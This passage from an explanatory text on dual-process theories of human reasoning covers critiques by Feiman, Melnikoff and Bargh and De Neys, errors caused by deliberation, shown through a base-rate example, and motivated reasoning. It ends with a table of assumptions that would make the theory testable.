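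Roman Feiman makes a more radical criticism, comparing the field with early research on children. Jean Piaget showed six-year-olds two equal rows of objects, then changed the length of one. The children said that the rows no longer had the same number, and Piaget concluded that they couldn't reason about number. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and discovered how much younger children know, without ever agreeing on why Piaget's task is hard. Everyone can see that "Jane is a teacher" is likelier than "Jane is a teacher and walks to work". Feiman thinks researchers should study how people know that, instead of inventing more traps. His criticism applies to much of the evidence on everyday arguments, which comes from conflict items. These items show how people fail when something tempts them, but provide little evidence of how often real arguments contain such temptations.

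Melnikoff and Bargh want to abandon the theory. On their view, the puzzle of how people switch between two systems exists only because the theory divides thinking into two systems that aren't real. Researchers could instead ask how much time and effort a problem needs, and when people put in that effort spontaneously. People might learn from experience that their first guesses are often wrong on a certain kind of problem, and try harder when they meet another one. This explanation avoids the puzzle because nothing has to compare the outputs of two systems.

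De Neys agrees that psychologists could study thinking without the framework but considers it a useful way to organise ideas. The seven cases support Melnikoff and Bargh on one point. The experiments used deadlines, memory tasks, instructions, numeracy tests and questionnaires as if all of them measured deliberation, and the results differed. In Isler and Yilmaz's study, training people improved their scores, but telling them to use reason did not. A researcher who treated instructions and training as separate things would have been less surprised. Still, even without the words "intuition" and "deliberation", researchers would have to find out when thinking longer about an argument helps.

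### Errors that deliberation creates

Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that intuition is responsible for all errors and deliberation for all correct answers. Deliberation can cause a mistake when people apply a rule that doesn't fit the case, and statistical rules are easy to misuse this way.

Take the study of 995 accountants and 5 clowns, from which researchers pick one person, L. Someone who has learned that base rates matter will say that L is probably an accountant, and they will usually be right. Now suppose that L came to the interview in a red nose and enormous shoes. Say that half of all clowns would do this, but only one accountant in 10,000. On average, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 of the clowns and 995 × 0.0001 = 0.1 of the accountants would turn up dressed like that. The chance that L is a clown is therefore

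2.5 / (2.5 + 0.1) = 96%

Someone who ignores the numbers and trusts the stereotype gets this case right, while someone who deliberately applies the rule "always follow the base rate" gets it wrong, because the rule leaves out how strong the other evidence is.

People have many chances to make the same mistake in arguments, such as dismissing a doctor's opinion as an appeal to authority or a good warning as a slippery slope.

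The corrective model can account for such errors, since a check can fail. But a person who applies such a rule blindly will look like a good reasoner in any study where the rule happens to give the right answer every time.

### The explanation of motivated reasoning

The two-process explanation of motivated reasoning has three premises: favouring arguments that suit us is an error, it begins in intuition, and deliberation could remove it. Together they imply that people would be less biased if they thought more.

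The case for calling the bias an error is strongest where people were asked for a fixed answer that they could have found, as with the gun-control table and the political syllogisms. The evidence on the death penalty and climate change makes it less clear that the bias is an error. People who trusted a study because it agreed with them may have been using their prior beliefs sensibly, as Clara and David did, and in Guess and Coppock's experiments both sides moved slightly towards the evidence. Slippery slopes raise the same doubt, because a person who dislikes the first step may also have good reasons to expect a bad ending. Kahan thinks the bias is an error that does the individual no harm.

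Some evidence supports the premise that the bias begins in intuition. In the 2024 experiment, half of the judgements came within about four seconds. In the climate experiments, time to think didn't reliably change the gap between Republicans and Democrats with the same measured beliefs, so most of the gap must have been there already. Edwards and Smith's results count against the premise, because their students seem to have underrated arguments partly by searching for objections. The data tables may not fit the division at all. If wishes affect only whether people go on to calculate, as Kahan suggests, the bias lies in the decision to deliberate, not in intuition or deliberation itself.

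The premise that deliberation could remove the bias has the least support. Time to think strengthened the effect of prior belief on judgements of climate arguments. Bonuses for accuracy didn't reduce the bias on political syllogisms, and Taber and Lodge's instructions to be objective didn't stop students from favouring their own side. Numerate people were about as partisan as others in most studies. The British experiments of 2025 did reduce the bias about prayer rooms, but by printing the percentages in the table, which left people with less thinking to do. The results with swapped arguments are more encouraging, but the swap changed whose reasons people thought they were judging, and perhaps not how long they thought.

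One of the premises can be false while another is true. Someone could accept that partisan judgements are errors with an intuitive origin and still expect that more thinking won't help, because people apply it mainly to arguments they dislike. That view fits more of the cases than the original explanation, and it is compatible with the revised model if unwelcome arguments have a lower threshold for triggering deliberation. Unlike the thesis of motivated System 2 reasoning, it doesn't imply that better reasoners are more partisan.

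### Can any result count against the theory?

Critics can complain that a theory fits every possible result if it lets deliberation correct an answer, rationalise it or do nothing. When people become more accurate with time to think, the explanation is that they corrected themselves. When they become more biased, it is that they rationalised, and when nothing changes, it is that they never started deliberating or were already right. Such a theory can explain the results for headlines and the opposite results for climate arguments equally well.

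Evans and Stanovich can answer that their theory predicts when each outcome will occur. Cognitive ability should help only when a problem takes effort and people are motivated to make that effort. People with higher ability do better on the usual version of the card puzzle, but ability makes little difference with certain realistic contents that make the right cards easy to see. The prediction could have failed, so the charge of being untestable doesn't hold for the theory as a whole.

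The theory is hard to test against much of what people say about arguments, because researchers rarely state in advance how strong the competing intuitions are, how much uncertainty a person will tolerate, or what the person knows. De Neys built the revised model partly to make such questions explicit, but did not set values for these factors. The table lists four assumptions that would make the theory easier to prove wrong, and a result that would count against each.

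| Assumption | How to test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated deadline and memory task together prevent deliberation | Fix both before the experiment | On exclusivity, any large share of right answers under those limits |
| People deliberate when competing intuitions are close in strength | Measure the strengths in a separate, hurried group | Other people think longest when one intuition clearly dominates |
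| Wishes lower the threshold for unwelcome arguments by a fixed amount | Match welcome and unwelcome arguments for strength | People give both the same amount of thought, or the difference changes unpredictably between topics |
| Deliberation corrects people who have the relevant knowledge and strengthens prior belief in those who don't | Teach half of them the relevant facts, then vary time to think | Time to think makes the taught group less accurate |

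Researchers need a separate group to measure the strengths of the intuitions, for the same reason as in the Tom W. experiment. If they infer the strengths from the answers they want to explain, whichever answer a person gave must have had the stronger intuition, and no result could contradict the model. The assumption about knowledge is the most useful for everyday arguments because it rules out one of the results that the theory now allows, which is that well-informed people rationalise on average. Taber and Lodge's better-informed students may already have done so.

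Stating the limits in advance would also end the argument over exclusivity. If researchers had agreed beforehand that a three-second deadline and a pattern of dots to remember are enough to prevent deliberation, exclusivity would already have failed for simple syllogisms, because people under both limits gave correct first answers no less often than others did.
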